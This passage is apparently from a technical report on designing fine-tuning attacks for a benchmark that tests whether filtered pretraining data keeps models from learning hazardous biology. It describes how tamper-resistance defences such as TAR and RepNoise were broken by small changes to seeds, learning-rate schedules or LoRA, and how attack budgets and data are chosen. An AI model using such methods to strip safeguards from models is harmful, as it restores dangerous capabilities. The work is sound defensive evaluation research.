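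O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest attack by every measure, but the margin depends heavily on the measure. They took 20 times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues, processed 2.5 times as many examples counting repeats, and used about 1.5 times as many unique examples.

O'Brien and colleagues took the largest value of each setting from any experiment in a study, so the products in the last column may not match any single run. Most rows can't be converted to tokens because they did not list the length of the examples. The step counts cover each full run, not just the steps the attack needed to succeed, and some runs by Qi, Wei and colleagues were much longer than necessary. OpenAI described its own attacks on gpt-oss as extensive but published no figures, so the comparison leaves them out.

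The size of the dataset seems to have determined the length of many of these attacks. Deeb and Roger's 1,570 steps are ten passes through 628 questions, and Łucki and colleagues' 3,000 steps are three passes through 1,000 examples. Dahlgren and Muhamed adapted their attacks from Tamirisa and colleagues and ran them for 500 steps, the most that the table lists for Tamirisa and colleagues. But they used batches of eight rather than 128, so they processed one-sixteenth as many examples.

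Other researchers fine-tune each model until it reaches a target loss. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining data as a stand-in for dangerous subjects. Like Shilov and colleagues, they then measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss, using medical papers. This gives each model its own figure, but a tester still has to decide when to stop if a model doesn't reach the target.

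### A fixed number of tokens or a share of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens in their attack, about 0.055% of the 550 billion they had trained each model on. The 412-million-parameter model has 8.2 billion pretraining tokens, so the same share would be 4.6 million tokens, or about 140 steps of the size they used. If the organizers instead kept the attack at 305 million tokens, it would equal 3.7% of the small model's pretraining.

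The argument for an absolute budget is that the amount of text and processor time an attacker has doesn't depend on how much the developer used for pretraining. Some evidence also suggests that the number of tokens needed to undo filtering hardly changes with model size. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of four sizes on educational web pages, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They filtered out the most strongly medical documents, which made up a fifth of the tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on papers from PubMed, a biomedical database, and counted the tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

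They also trained a second set of models with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. The proposed track's fixed recipe would rule out this extra step, but the comparison is useful. The percentages in the table give the attack's size as a share of pretraining tokens, calculated at 20 tokens per parameter.

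| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens (0.0058%) | 0.39 million tokens (0.017%) |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens (0.0027%) | 0.47 million tokens (0.010%) |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens (0.0012%) | 1.58 million tokens (0.015%) |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens (0.0005%) | 2.09 million tokens (0.010%) |

For filtering alone, the number of tokens barely changed while the share fell about twelvefold. Rathi and Radford likewise found, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining compute. A budget that grew in proportion to pretraining would therefore make a larger filtered model look weaker, even if an attacker needed just as much text to break it. For the suppressed models, the share stayed within a narrow range while the number of tokens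 rose about fivefold, so neither a fixed number of tokens nor a fixed share of pretraining suits both defences.

The argument for scaling the budget is that a benchmark uses small models as stand-ins for large ones, and a full-sized attack would erase all trace of the filter from a small model. The filtered models of Shilov and colleagues, with 254 million parameters, had all caught up with the baseline within about 184 million tokens of mixed text. After 305 million tokens, they would probably all have passed it, leaving little difference to rank them by.

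But the 0.055% share doesn't transfer well either. It would allow only about 2 million tokens against the models of Shilov and colleagues, or roughly four of their steps. Against the largest model of Glarou and Jaggi, it would allow 11 million tokens, more than 100 times what filtering alone withstood. Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of unfiltered model that the attacked model has to match. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model was trained on the same kind of Wikipedia articles used in the attack. Glarou and Jaggi's was trained mostly on web pages, so a filtered model could match its loss on PubMed partly by learning the style of medical papers.

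Within one scale of the proposed track, setting the attack's size as a fixed number of tokens or as a fixed share of pretraining gives the same attack, because the fixed recipe trains every model at that scale on the same number of tokens. The choice matters when someone compares results across scales or uses a small model's result to predict how well a large one would resist attack. The organizers could therefore run trial attacks on the unfiltered baseline and one simple filtered model, use them to set a separate token budget for each scale, and publish each budget both as a number of tokens and as a share of pretraining.

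### The cost of an attack and of a pretraining run

Each pretraining run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 15,600 H100 hours. They write that the fine-tuning ("these attacks") took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which are about as fast as H100s. This most naturally means 17 hours per run, or 34 processor hours, but it could also mean 17 hours for all four runs against one model. The arithmetic is consistent with both readings. The fine-tuning would be about a quarter as efficient per token as the pretraining under the first, which is plausible for a small job, and about equally efficient under the second.

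The attack runs took far less processor time than pretraining on either reading. If each run took 34 processor hours, it used about 1/460 as much processor time as pretraining the model, and all four together used less than 1%. If the 17 hours covered all four, they used about 0.2%. Organizers with enough computing power to pretrain a model on every submission can therefore attack it for much longer than O'Brien and colleagues did. An attack ten times as long would take at most 340 processor hours, or 2% of a pretraining run. Tuning would add to this. An example in Hossain and colleagues' toolkit uses 50 trials, which could take up to 1,700 processor hours if each were as long as the original runs.

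O'Brien and colleagues doubt that 10,000 steps is a large attack in absolute terms. They argue that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run more, and that a few thousand extra would cost very little. By their timing, 3,000 more steps would take at most about ten processor hours. Resistance to 10,000 steps therefore doesn't show that filtering would deter a determined attacker.

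Glarou and Jaggi are similarly cautious about their own figures. Suppression made their largest model about 20 times as resistant as filtering alone did, yet the model still caught up after 2.09 million tokens. Training on that many tokens would take about seven minutes on two processors at the speed O'Brien and colleagues reported for a much larger model. One defence can therefore be many times as resistant as another and still take very little computing time to defeat, which a benchmark that published only ratios would not show.

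### Several budgets from one run

A tester can cover several attack budgets in one long run by pausing to test the model at each budget. This requires some extra testing but avoids a separate attack for each one. Dahlgren and Muhamed tested every 100 steps. They point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps before collapsing is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, although a test at the end could give both the same result. Some of their models also temporarily recovered during the attack, so a single test can give an unusually good or bad result.

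The ranking of two defences can reverse during an attack. Rathi and Radford compared document filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that Shilov and colleagues also tested. Before the attack, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered model. But its loss dropped steeply as soon as fine-tuning began, and at 1.8 billion parameters it needed only about two-thirds as many tokens as the filtered model to match the baseline. A tester who stopped very early would therefore rank RMU first, even though the filtered model took more fine-tuning to reach the baseline.

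One defense's lead over another can also disappear as the attack continues. Glarou and Jaggi compared their suppressed models with models trained with token filtering, which hides individual medical words rather than whole documents. At the largest model size, the suppressed model needed about nine times as many attack tokens as the token-filtered model to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed. But when they continued the attack to 0.08% of pretraining, or about 16 million tokens, the two models did about equally well on medical exam questions. The first measurement used running text and the second used questions, so the change is not due to the longer attack alone, but stopping at the PubMed threshold would have hidden it.

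For a model like those of O'Brien and colleagues, the organizers could test the model after 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 steps, or roughly 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 million tokens. This spacing puts more tests early in the run, when suppressed knowledge tends to return. The organizers should keep the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. Many training schedules lower it gradually towards the end, so an attacker who planned to stop at step 1,000 would have lowered it by then and would get a different model from the one at step 1,000 of a longer run. Early tests in the longer run could then make the model look more resistant than it is.

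The run still needs a cut-off, and it would be better to base it on when the attacker runs out of useful text than to choose 10,000 steps because it is a round number. If several more passes through the largest dataset an attacker could plausibly assemble no longer improve the model's score on the target subject, further steps are unlikely to add much. The organizers could find this point in trial runs and set the cut-off just beyond it.

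Another possible limit is the cost of getting the knowledge elsewhere, since nobody would spend more than that on an attack. For small research models this limit is close to zero, because an attacker would download a better model instead. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, answered 46.28% of the WMDP-Bio cloze questions correctly when O'Brien and colleagues tested it, against 36.34% for their own unfiltered model. The argument is stronger for a model that would be the most capable one available for download. The organizers would have to work out the limit for such a model and then scale it down to the ones they can afford to train.

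The organizers can also choose a cut-off solely to rank the submissions. They can stop once every submission's model has matched the unfiltered baseline, because the order in which the models did so is then known. If the money or the text runs out before some models match the baseline, the organizers can say only that those models would need more than the tested budget, not how much more.

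## Which text the attack should use

A fine-tuning attack trains a model on a particular subject, so the organizers' choice of text decides which subject the track tests. If they attack with virology papers, the track will measure how well each corpus keeps a model from learning virology, even if an entrant tried to remove toxicology. If the filters and test questions come from the same source as the attack text, a corpus may rank high mainly because its filter fits that source.

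### One collection of papers with three uses

O'Brien and colleagues took their attack text from the WMDP-Bio forget corpus, a collection of 24,453 PubMed papers. The WMDP team assembled it for unlearning experiments, as an example of what a model should forget, and shares it with researchers who register. The team also made a "retain" corpus of 66,360 papers on general biology, which a model should still understand after unlearning.

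The forget corpus was also the source of the filter's blocklist. According to the appendix of *Deep Ignorance*, the team drew the blocklist's 6,178 terms from 15,231 of the papers and kept 4,888 others for tuning and testing its filters. The corpus also overlaps with the test, because it includes papers that WMDP's creators used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. They have not published which question came from which paper.

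This was a reasonable way to study one filter. O'Brien and colleagues defined their target as whatever WMDP-Bio measures, without taking on the harder job of deciding exactly which knowledge a model should lack. The overlap probably affected their result in two opposite ways. The filter fitted the attack and the test unusually well, which would make it look more effective than it would against a related danger. But the attack text probably contained many of the test answers, which would make the attack harder to resist. Their experiments don't show which effect was larger.

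### When entrants define the subject differently

In a contest, the same overlap would favour entrants who adopted WMDP's definition of the subject. Suppose experts recognize ten dangerous topics, WMDP-Bio covers six of them, and the pool contains 100 documents on each of the ten. Entrant A removes 90% of the documents on the six topics and none on the other four. Entrant B removes 80% of the documents on all ten.

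| | Left on the six tested topics | Left on the other four | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant A | 60 | 400 | 460 |
| Entrant B | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Entrant A would probably rank higher, since its model has seen half as many documents on the tested topics. Yet its corpus contains more than twice as many dangerous documents as entrant B's. Entrant B may also lose points for general capability, because it removed more text. A longer attack with the same papers wouldn't correct the ranking, because neither the papers nor the questions cover the other four topics.

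A filter can also miss relevant documents because they use different words. O'Brien and colleagues worried about this because the forget corpus consists almost entirely of scientific papers. The same knowledge could appear in a lecture, a news report or an exam. They had a language model rewrite papers in other forms and added the results to the data for training and testing their filters. They also added web documents that another language model had labelled.

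However, they took those web documents from the ones the blocklist had already flagged. The test set contained 1,027 that the language model had labelled as threat-related, and the published catch rates imply that the blocklist caught all of them, as expected given how they were chosen. The blocklist's overall catch rate of about 98% therefore shows little about how well it catches web pages that discuss the subject in other terms. If such pages taught the model answers to WMDP-Bio questions, its score before the attack would rise, but the organizers wouldn't detect anything the model learned that the questions don't cover.

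Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge a similar weakness in their study of medical knowledge. They used the same classifier to filter the corpus and to sort the held-out web pages on which they measured medical and general loss. A medical page misclassified as general could stay in the training corpus, and a similar page could end up in the general test set. They partly addressed this by testing on outside material, including PubMed papers and medical exams.

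The organizers could reduce these problems by publishing a definition of the subject, with some labelled examples for entrants to build filters from. A separate group of specialists, working from the same definition, would choose the attack text from other sources and keep it private until the submissions were in. A filter that relied on quirks of the labelled examples would then have less of an advantage. The definition could still be too narrow, and the specialists should check that the attack text and the questions cover every topic in it.

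### Text with the answers and text without them

Attacks on the same subject can differ in whether their text contains the answers to the test questions. If it does, the model's score may rise only because it has memorized them. If the text covers the subject but omits those answers, the model has to rely on what it already knew or infer them from related facts.

Leaving the answers out of the attack text also makes the test a better measure of how dangerous an attack would be. O'Brien and colleagues remark that a model with a search tool probably gives an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the search tool directly. Similarly, an attacker who already has a paper gains less from a model that repeats it than from one that can answer questions the paper doesn't address. A model might still save the attacker time by explaining or combining what is in the text, so the organizers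 should report separate scores for questions the text answers and questions it doesn't.

They can't easily do this with WMDP-Bio, since nobody outside the project knows which papers contain which answers. Even removing the source papers might not be enough, because papers on the same subject often repeat each other's findings. Deeb and Roger also found that some of the questions used the same information and others tested skills, so they made a reduced version with less overlap before splitting it into attack and test facts. They warn that such datasets are hard to build, and that the method doesn't suit a broad skill such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

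O'Brien and colleagues based 1,000 questions on the abstracts of 1,000 known papers in the forget corpus. A tester could fine-tune on the other 23,453 papers and then ask these questions without showing the abstracts. The tester would also have to search those 23,453 papers for the answers and drop any question they answered. Comparing the results with those of an attack that used all the papers would roughly show how much of the gain came from direct exposure to the answers.

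The form of the text may matter too. Deeb and Roger tried several kinds of training on their attack facts, including plain text and multiple-choice questions. Training on the complete question, with the letter and wording of the right answer, recovered the most hidden knowledge. They were attacking unlearned models, so a filtered model, which has nothing hidden to recover, might respond differently. An attack made of questions would also give a model practice at the test itself, which the organizers would have to allow for.

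Adding harmless text seems to matter less. An attacker might add it to keep the model from losing general ability while it learns the target subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that mixing WikiText into the forget corpus did not improve the attack, so they reported only the attacks that used the forget corpus alone. They give no figures for the mixed runs, and they tested only one kind of harmless text. Still, their finding supports spending the whole token budget on the target subject by default. The organizers could then try a mixture on a few models to check that it makes no difference.

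### Is good data the attacker's main cost?

O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good text, since the computation is so cheap. They cite WMDP's creators, who reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and evaluations, and infer that high-quality data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert work. Dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, because WMDP covers fairly harmless proxy knowledge.

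The $200,000 is a poor estimate of what an attacker would spend, though, because it includes the cost of writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and of work on other subjects, such as cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues caution that the link between the effort put into a dataset and the success of an attack "is not well understood".

Results from medicine suggest that an attack can need very little text. The largest filtered model of Glarou and Jaggi needed 0.10 million tokens to match the unfiltered model's loss, or about 16 papers at the forget corpus's average of about 6,200 tokens each. The suppressed model needed about 335 papers' worth. The attack text came from a public collection, and no specialist had to select it. These results show that access to data doesn't always limit an attack, but they can't settle the question for dangerous biology, because matching the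 loss on medical papers is much easier than answering specialist questions.

The organizers could test how the attack's success depends on its text by using a harmless subject, so that publishing the results wouldn't help an attacker. They would fine-tune copies of one filtered model on 250, 2,500 and 25,000 papers, repeating the smaller sets so that every attack had the same number of steps. If 250 papers worked almost as well as 25,000, the cost of data would offer little protection. They could then replace specially selected papers with randomly chosen ones on the same subject to see how much the selection matters.

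Until someone does this, a ready-made corpus is a cautious choice for a benchmark attack, because it tests the model against an attacker who already has suitable data. A developer who expects a shortage of data to protect a model needs a different test that uses the smaller, lower-quality collection an attacker could realistically obtain.

### A proxy corpus, a harmless subject or invented facts

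The organizers could use an existing proxy corpus such as WMDP's, choose a harmless subject as a stand-in, or plant invented facts in the pool that entrants select their text from. Deeb and Roger wanted their own datasets to have three properties, which are useful for comparing these options. The original model should already have learned the facts in pretraining, learning some of the facts should not help with the others, and the data should resemble what developers want to remove.

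| Attack text | Can organizers separate attack facts from test facts? | Does a small unfiltered model know the subject? | Resemblance to dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio forget corpus | Only in part | Barely | Close |
| Medical papers | With effort | To some extent | Uncertain |
| Invented facts | Yes, if the facts are independent | Only if enough documents contain them | Weak |

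The main advantage of the WMDP corpus is that specialists chose it to represent the knowledge that worries developers. Using it would also let organizers compare their results with those of O'Brien and colleagues. But a model has to be fairly capable before filtering can lower its WMDP-Bio score by much. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model got only about half of the full set of questions right, even after training on 550 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of the same size would train on 138 billion tokens and would probably score lower. Another drawback is that any researcher who registers can get the corpus, so entrants could build their filters from the attack text.

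Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. They treated biology as the neighbouring subject the model should keep, much as a developer might want to remove weapons-related virology but keep the rest of the life sciences. Because medicine is harmless, organizers could also publish everything, including every medical page that an entrant removed or missed. O'Brien and colleagues, as a precaution, withheld the pretraining documents they had filtered out.

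Small models have trouble with medical questions too. In early experiments, Rathi and Radford found that even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on the relevant tests after training on general web pages, so they switched to a more educational selection. Their smaller models were still too weak for the question tests to show whether filtering had worked. Glarou and Jaggi dealt with this by measuring the probability a model gave to the correct answer, which can change even while accuracy stays near chance. A track with small models could do the same if the pool contained enough medical text for the unfiltered baseline to learn something.

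The filter and the attack can still overlap when the domain is medicine. Rathi and Radford built their classifier on small language models trained on text that was half PubMed papers, from the same public collection they later used for the attack. They also used PubMed papers as some of the classifier's labelled examples and to measure medical loss. They trained their unlearning baseline, RMU, on PubMed text too, so the comparison with filtering wasn't clearly unfair. In a contest, however, an entrant who built a filter from PubMed would have an advantage over one who used patient leaflets.

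It is also unclear whether success with medicine would carry over to hazardous capabilities, and Glarou and Jaggi caution that their results may not. A narrower subject could make up much less than the fifth of the corpus they removed, so a filter would have to find fewer documents among a larger number of harmless ones. The organizers could include a second, rarer stand-in subject to check whether the same filtering methods do well on both.

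Adding invented facts to the pretraining pool would give the organizers the most control. For example, they could write thousands of documents about an imaginary family of plants and scatter them through the pool. Entrants would receive a description of the topic and a few example documents, and would have to find and remove the rest. The attack would fine-tune each model on documents about half of the facts, and the organizers would then test the model on both halves. They would know which documents each entrant had missed and which answers the attack text contained.

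In the nearest precedent, Deeb and Roger taught random birth years to a finished model, but facts learned in fine-tuning may be easier to erase than those learned in pretraining. Facts planted in the pool would avoid this problem because the unfiltered baseline would learn them during pretraining. The organizers would first need trial runs to find out how many documents a small model needs to learn each fact.

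But imaginary plants would probably be too easy to filter out. Their names would appear nowhere else, so an entrant could delete every page that mentioned them without losing any useful science. Real virology is difficult to filter because it shares its vocabulary and methods with medicine and ordinary biology. The organizers could make the task harder by mixing invented facts into pages of real botany that entrants would want to keep. Even then, the method would work only in the filtering track, because entrants in the mixing track can bring their own text, which would not contain the planted documents.

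For a first version of the track, medicine seems the best subject for ranking submissions at small scales, with separate sources for the filter examples and the attack text. Planted facts could be added to the filtering track to measure how much each filter missed. To check whether the medical ranking holds for dangerous biology, the organizers could ask a few entrants with high, middling and low scores to apply the same filtering methods to that subject. The organizers would then train large models on the filtered corpora and attack them with WMDP's forget corpus. If the order changed, the medical ranking would be a poor guide to which methods work on dangerous biology.

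## One fixed attack or a search for the strongest

Once the organizers have settled the budget and the text, they still have to choose a learning rate, a schedule for raising and lowering it during the run, and a method, such as full-parameter fine-tuning or LoRA. They could use one combination of these settings on every submission, or try many combinations on each model and count only the most successful.

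A fixed attack costs little, and anyone can repeat it. The argument for a search has three premises:

1. Someone who has downloaded a model can attack it as often as they like and keep the best result.
2. The settings that work best on one model may work badly on another.
3. Entrants who know the attack in advance can prepare for it.

A fixed attack can make every corpus look more resistant than it is, and it can exaggerate the resistance of some more than others. Suppose the organizers attack two models at a low and a high learning rate. Model A matches the unfiltered baseline after 3,000 steps at the low rate and 5,000 at the high one, while model B takes 4,000 and 2,500. Organizers who used only the low rate would rank B first. But an attacker who tried both rates and used the faster one for each model would need 3,000 steps for A and 2,500 for B, so A is the more resistant model.

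Few people would dispute that attackers can try more than once. The open questions are how much the attack's settings matter for models trained on different corpora, and whether searching for the strongest attack is worth the effort.

### Two defences that failed after small changes

Much of the evidence that settings matter comes from experiments that Qi, Wei and colleagues published in 2024. They retested two post-training defences on models the defences' developers had released, using only the kinds of attack the developers had said they covered. Tamirisa and colleagues had presented one of these defences, TAR, as the first to withstand their rigorous testing. The other, RepNoise, trains a model to push its internal activations on harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Rosati and colleagues introduced it in *Representation Noising* (2024), where it was the only defence they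 compared that consistently gave significant resistance to every attack they tried.

Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the developers' attacks, changing only the random seeds, and both defences failed in some runs. The most successful attack raised TAR's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from about 25% to over 60%, close to the original model's score. The attacks became more reliable when the researchers kept the same settings but replaced the developers' custom training code with a widely used library.

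Changing the learning-rate schedule also helped against TAR. In the original attacks, the loss often shot up in the first few steps because the gradients, which set the size of each weight update, were enormous. Qi, Wei and colleagues suspect that these large updates damaged the model. They raised the learning rate more slowly at the start and lowered it gradually afterwards. The loss then fell smoothly, and the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. TAR may therefore have resisted the original attacks largely because their learning rates rose too quickly.

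LoRA also broke TAR, as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported. But their main table showed the average over 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA. An average can hide such a failure. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% accuracy and two raised it to 65%, the average would be about 28%. Qi, Wei and colleagues argue that the worst result matters more for security, since an attacker would choose the method that works.

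Scores also depended on how testers asked the questions. An early version of TAR scored at chance on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, but above 45% when Qi, Wei and colleagues put each question in the model's usual chat format and read the whole reply. The developers' next version no longer had this weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions. A track that searched over attacks but used only one prompt format could still miss some of a model's knowledge.

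Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend that testers design attacks for the particular defence and standardize their evaluations. A benchmark can't fully do both, because attacks designed separately for each entry are no longer the same attack. The researchers' comparison with burglary-resistant safes suggests a compromise. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but the expert can use those tools differently on each safe.

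### Thousands of examples or hundreds of steps

TAR and RepNoise fit a pattern that Casper and colleagues describe, in which defenses reported to resist fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more withstand only several hundred steps in outside tests. The size of this gap is uncertain because sources report it in different units. Hossain and colleagues, citing a 2025 preprint of the Casper paper, give both figures in steps, which implies a factor of ten or more. The 2026 journal version gives the reported resistance in examples and the outside result in steps. At a batch size of 64, an attack of 300 steps processes 19,200 examples, so the two figures could describe about the same amount of training. The comparison is clearer for TAR because both figures are in steps. Its developers claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, and Qi, Wei and colleagues largely undid it in runs of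 1,000.

Developers may find fewer weaknesses than outsiders partly because they test their defences against attacks similar to those they designed them to resist. Casper and colleagues note that several teams trained their defences against only a narrow class of tampering. They also warn that the lack of common tests could encourage developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. Independent organizers would remove some of this bias, but entrants could still build their corpora around an attack the organizers had announced.

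### A search across 21 finished models

In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues ran the most systematic search discussed here so far. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. Of the nine kinds of tampering they used, six fine-tune the model on harmful requests and answers, two fine-tune it on harmless text, and one adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

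The team ran 40 trials for each model and each fine-tuning attack. Optuna, an optimization program, chose each trial's settings based on earlier results. The learning rate could vary by a factor of 1,000 and the length of the run from 16 to 1,024 steps. The schedule, the prompt format and the size of any LoRA adapter could also vary. Every fine-tuning attack used 1,350 training examples. The attack on prompt representations took seven or eight times as much compute per run, so the team used one published configuration instead of searching.

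Harmfulness was measured with StrongREJECT, which scores responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where a high score means that the model complied and gave a specific, convincing answer. A trial counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Under this rule, the most harmful attack on each model brought its StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In shorter searches on larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93.

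These results partly support the case for trying several attacks. One form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply when a request has a particular framing, was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models. A tester who used only that attack would have missed the worst case for the other seven. However, the choice of method made little difference on average. This form of jailbreak-tuning scored 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary full-parameter fine-tuning on harmful data and 0.81 for LoRA. All three averages come from tuned attacks, so they don't measure how much weaker an untuned attack would have been.

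Hossain and colleagues also ran 70 trials on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 64 harmful examples, and the best reached a StrongREJECT score of about 0.63. Letting Optuna choose among more optimization algorithms produced no stronger attack, but using 3,000 examples raised the best score to about 0.7. An organizer with limited money might therefore do better to improve the attack's data than to test every technical option.

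All of this concerns refusal, but the framework could also test whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge, since it includes the WMDP questions. Its attack settings probably wouldn't transfer directly, because even at their maximum length, 1,350 examples contain less than 3 million tokens, about a hundredth of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used to teach models the missing biology.

### Attacks that ruin the model

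The 10% rule is a utility constraint. It makes an attack count only if the model keeps most of its general ability. In symbols, Hossain and colleagues looked for the settings

$$c^{*} = \arg\max_{c}\; H(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(c) \ge 0.9\,U_0$$

where *H*(*c*) is the harmfulness score after an attack with settings *c*, *U*(*c*) is the MMLU-Pro score after the same attack, and *U*₀ is the score before it.

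If the search isn't required to preserve the model's capabilities, the strongest attack can leave the model nearly useless. Full-parameter fine-tuning with settings chosen only for harmfulness reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model this degraded may comply with every request but give an attacker little help.

Optuna optimized only for harmfulness, and the team applied the constraint after the trials had finished. Some of the 40 trials may therefore have tested settings that ruined the model. A search that applied the constraint from the start might have found stronger attacks that satisfied it.

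Sampling error also makes the cut-off inexact, so a trial near it could pass or fail partly by luck. The team measured MMLU-Pro on 560 questions. For a model with 45% accuracy, a relative loss of 10% is 4.5 percentage points, and the standard error of one such measurement is about 2.1 points.

The constraint can't detect damage done before the attack, because it compares each model with its own pre-attack score. TAR reduced the worst-case harmfulness of Llama 3 8B Instruct by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. The corpus track would therefore also need its separate minimum for general ability before the attack.

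A utility constraint would probably exclude fewer attacks in the corpus track than in a test of refusal. A model that has lost most of its abilities can still comply with a harmful request, but it is unlikely to answer specialist virology questions correctly. In the corpus track, the constraint would mainly exclude attacks that teach virology but damage the model's other abilities.

MMLU-Pro would be a poor test for this purpose at small scales. It has up to ten choices per question, and a model with 412 million parameters would probably score close to chance, so a 10% drop in its score would mean little. The organizers could instead limit how much the model's loss on varied text rises. They should also test practical biology, because a model could pass a general exam after losing the skills an attacker wanted to use. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues found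 that changes in MMLU-Pro scores had little relation to changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills.

### Models trained with the same recipe

The evidence that models need different attack settings comes mostly from finished models with different architectures and post-training. In the corpus track, models at the same scale would differ only in their data, so their best settings should be more alike.

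The failures that Qi, Wei and colleagues found also depended on features that a filtered model lacks. TAR trains a model to resist fine-tuning, and this made the first steps of fine-tuning unstable. Ordinary pretraining on a filtered corpus is not designed to create such resistance, so an attack mostly has to teach the model new material. A learning rate that works for one model will probably work for another trained with the same recipe.

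The organizers should test this prediction. They could run the attack at five learning rates on the unfiltered baseline, a carefully filtered model and a model trained on an unusual mixture of text. If the same rate worked best for all three, a fixed attack would be fairly safe to use. If the best rates differed but the order of the models stayed the same at every rate, a fixed attack would still rank them correctly, though it would overstate their resistance.

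Exceptions are most likely to come from entrants in the mixing track, because they can add their own text. One of them might find a mixture that makes the model hard to fine-tune at the organizers' chosen learning rate. No result described here shows that data alone can do this, but a contest would give people a reason to try.

### Predicting other attacks from a few

A search would be unnecessary if a handful of attacks revealed how a model would respond to the rest. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found some support for this. They tested models with a variety of attacks meant to draw out capabilities, and found that the models' resistance lay in a low-dimensional subspace. Roughly, a few numbers for each model and a few for each attack account for most of the results. If *r* is the resistance of model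 *i* to attack *j*, then

$$r_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{ik}\,b_{jk}$$

with a small *K*. The numbers *a* describe the model and the numbers *b* describe the attack. If *K* were 2, for example, the organizers could estimate a new model's two numbers from a few contrasting attacks and use them to predict its resistance to others whose *b* values they already knew.

They would first have to learn those *b* values by running many attacks on pilot models. The pilot models should include filtered ones, because the numbers that describe how well a safeguard hides knowledge may not describe how slowly a model learns. Casper and colleagues say that researchers still don't know in general which attack settings a thorough test needs and which are redundant. A pilot could answer this for one scale and one recipe, which is easier than answering it for all open-weight models.

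A developer deciding whether to release a single model can put all its effort into finding the worst outcome for that model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, reports on adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss before its release. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model for which anyone had reported such tests before release. Benchmark organizers have to divide their effort among many submissions and test each equally hard, so their strongest attack will usually be weaker than one by a specialist team working on a single model.

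Che, Casper and colleagues also found that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with the success of prompt-only attacks, including ones they had held back for testing. But the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and a track limited to fine-tuning would miss this weakness.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more broadly against testing only one kind of tampering, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. One of the three models it evaluates, SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, came from safety pretraining. But Hossain and colleagues found that, for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, their attack on prompt representations raised harmfulness less than the attacks on weights did.

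Whether the organizers need to test these other routes depends on what a corpus is supposed to prevent. Changing internal representations can bring out a suppressed behaviour, but it can't supply detailed facts that the weights don't contain. Merging the model with another might supply them. Fine-tuning on the missing subject is therefore the most direct test of a knowledge filter. Leaving out attacks on internal representations matters more when the corpus is meant to shape behaviour.

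### What 40 trials would cost

Forty trials of the attack by O'Brien and colleagues would take an estimated 340 to 1,360 processor hours, or about 2% to 9% of a pretraining run. The higher figure assumes 34 hours per trial, and both figures exclude testing.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps of fine-tuning likely cost about $200. At that price, 40 trials would cost $8,000 per submission, or $168,000 for twenty submissions and the baseline.

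The table compares several designs using the higher estimate. The grid in the second row consists of six published combinations of settings. The organizers would reveal the two extra attacks only after the deadline.

| Design | Runs per model | Processor hours per model | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed attack | 1 | 34 | 0.2% |
| Grid of six, plus two revealed later | 8 | 272 | 1.7% |
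| 40-trial search with one kind of attack | 40 | 1,360 | 8.7% |
| 40-trial search with each of eight kinds | 320 | 10,880 | 70% |

At the smallest scale of *DataComp-LM*, 40 attacks of 305 million tokens each would process about 12 billion tokens, more than the 8.2 billion used to pretrain the model. A search at that scale would make sense only with a smaller token budget, though training a model that small takes little compute anyway.

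The organizers could save money by stopping weak trials early. Forty runs of 1,000 steps and four full runs with the best settings would take about 272 hours, a fifth of the time needed for 40 full runs. But settings that work quickly at first may not be the best over 10,000 steps, so a shortened search could discard the strongest attack. A pilot with full-length runs would show how often this happens.

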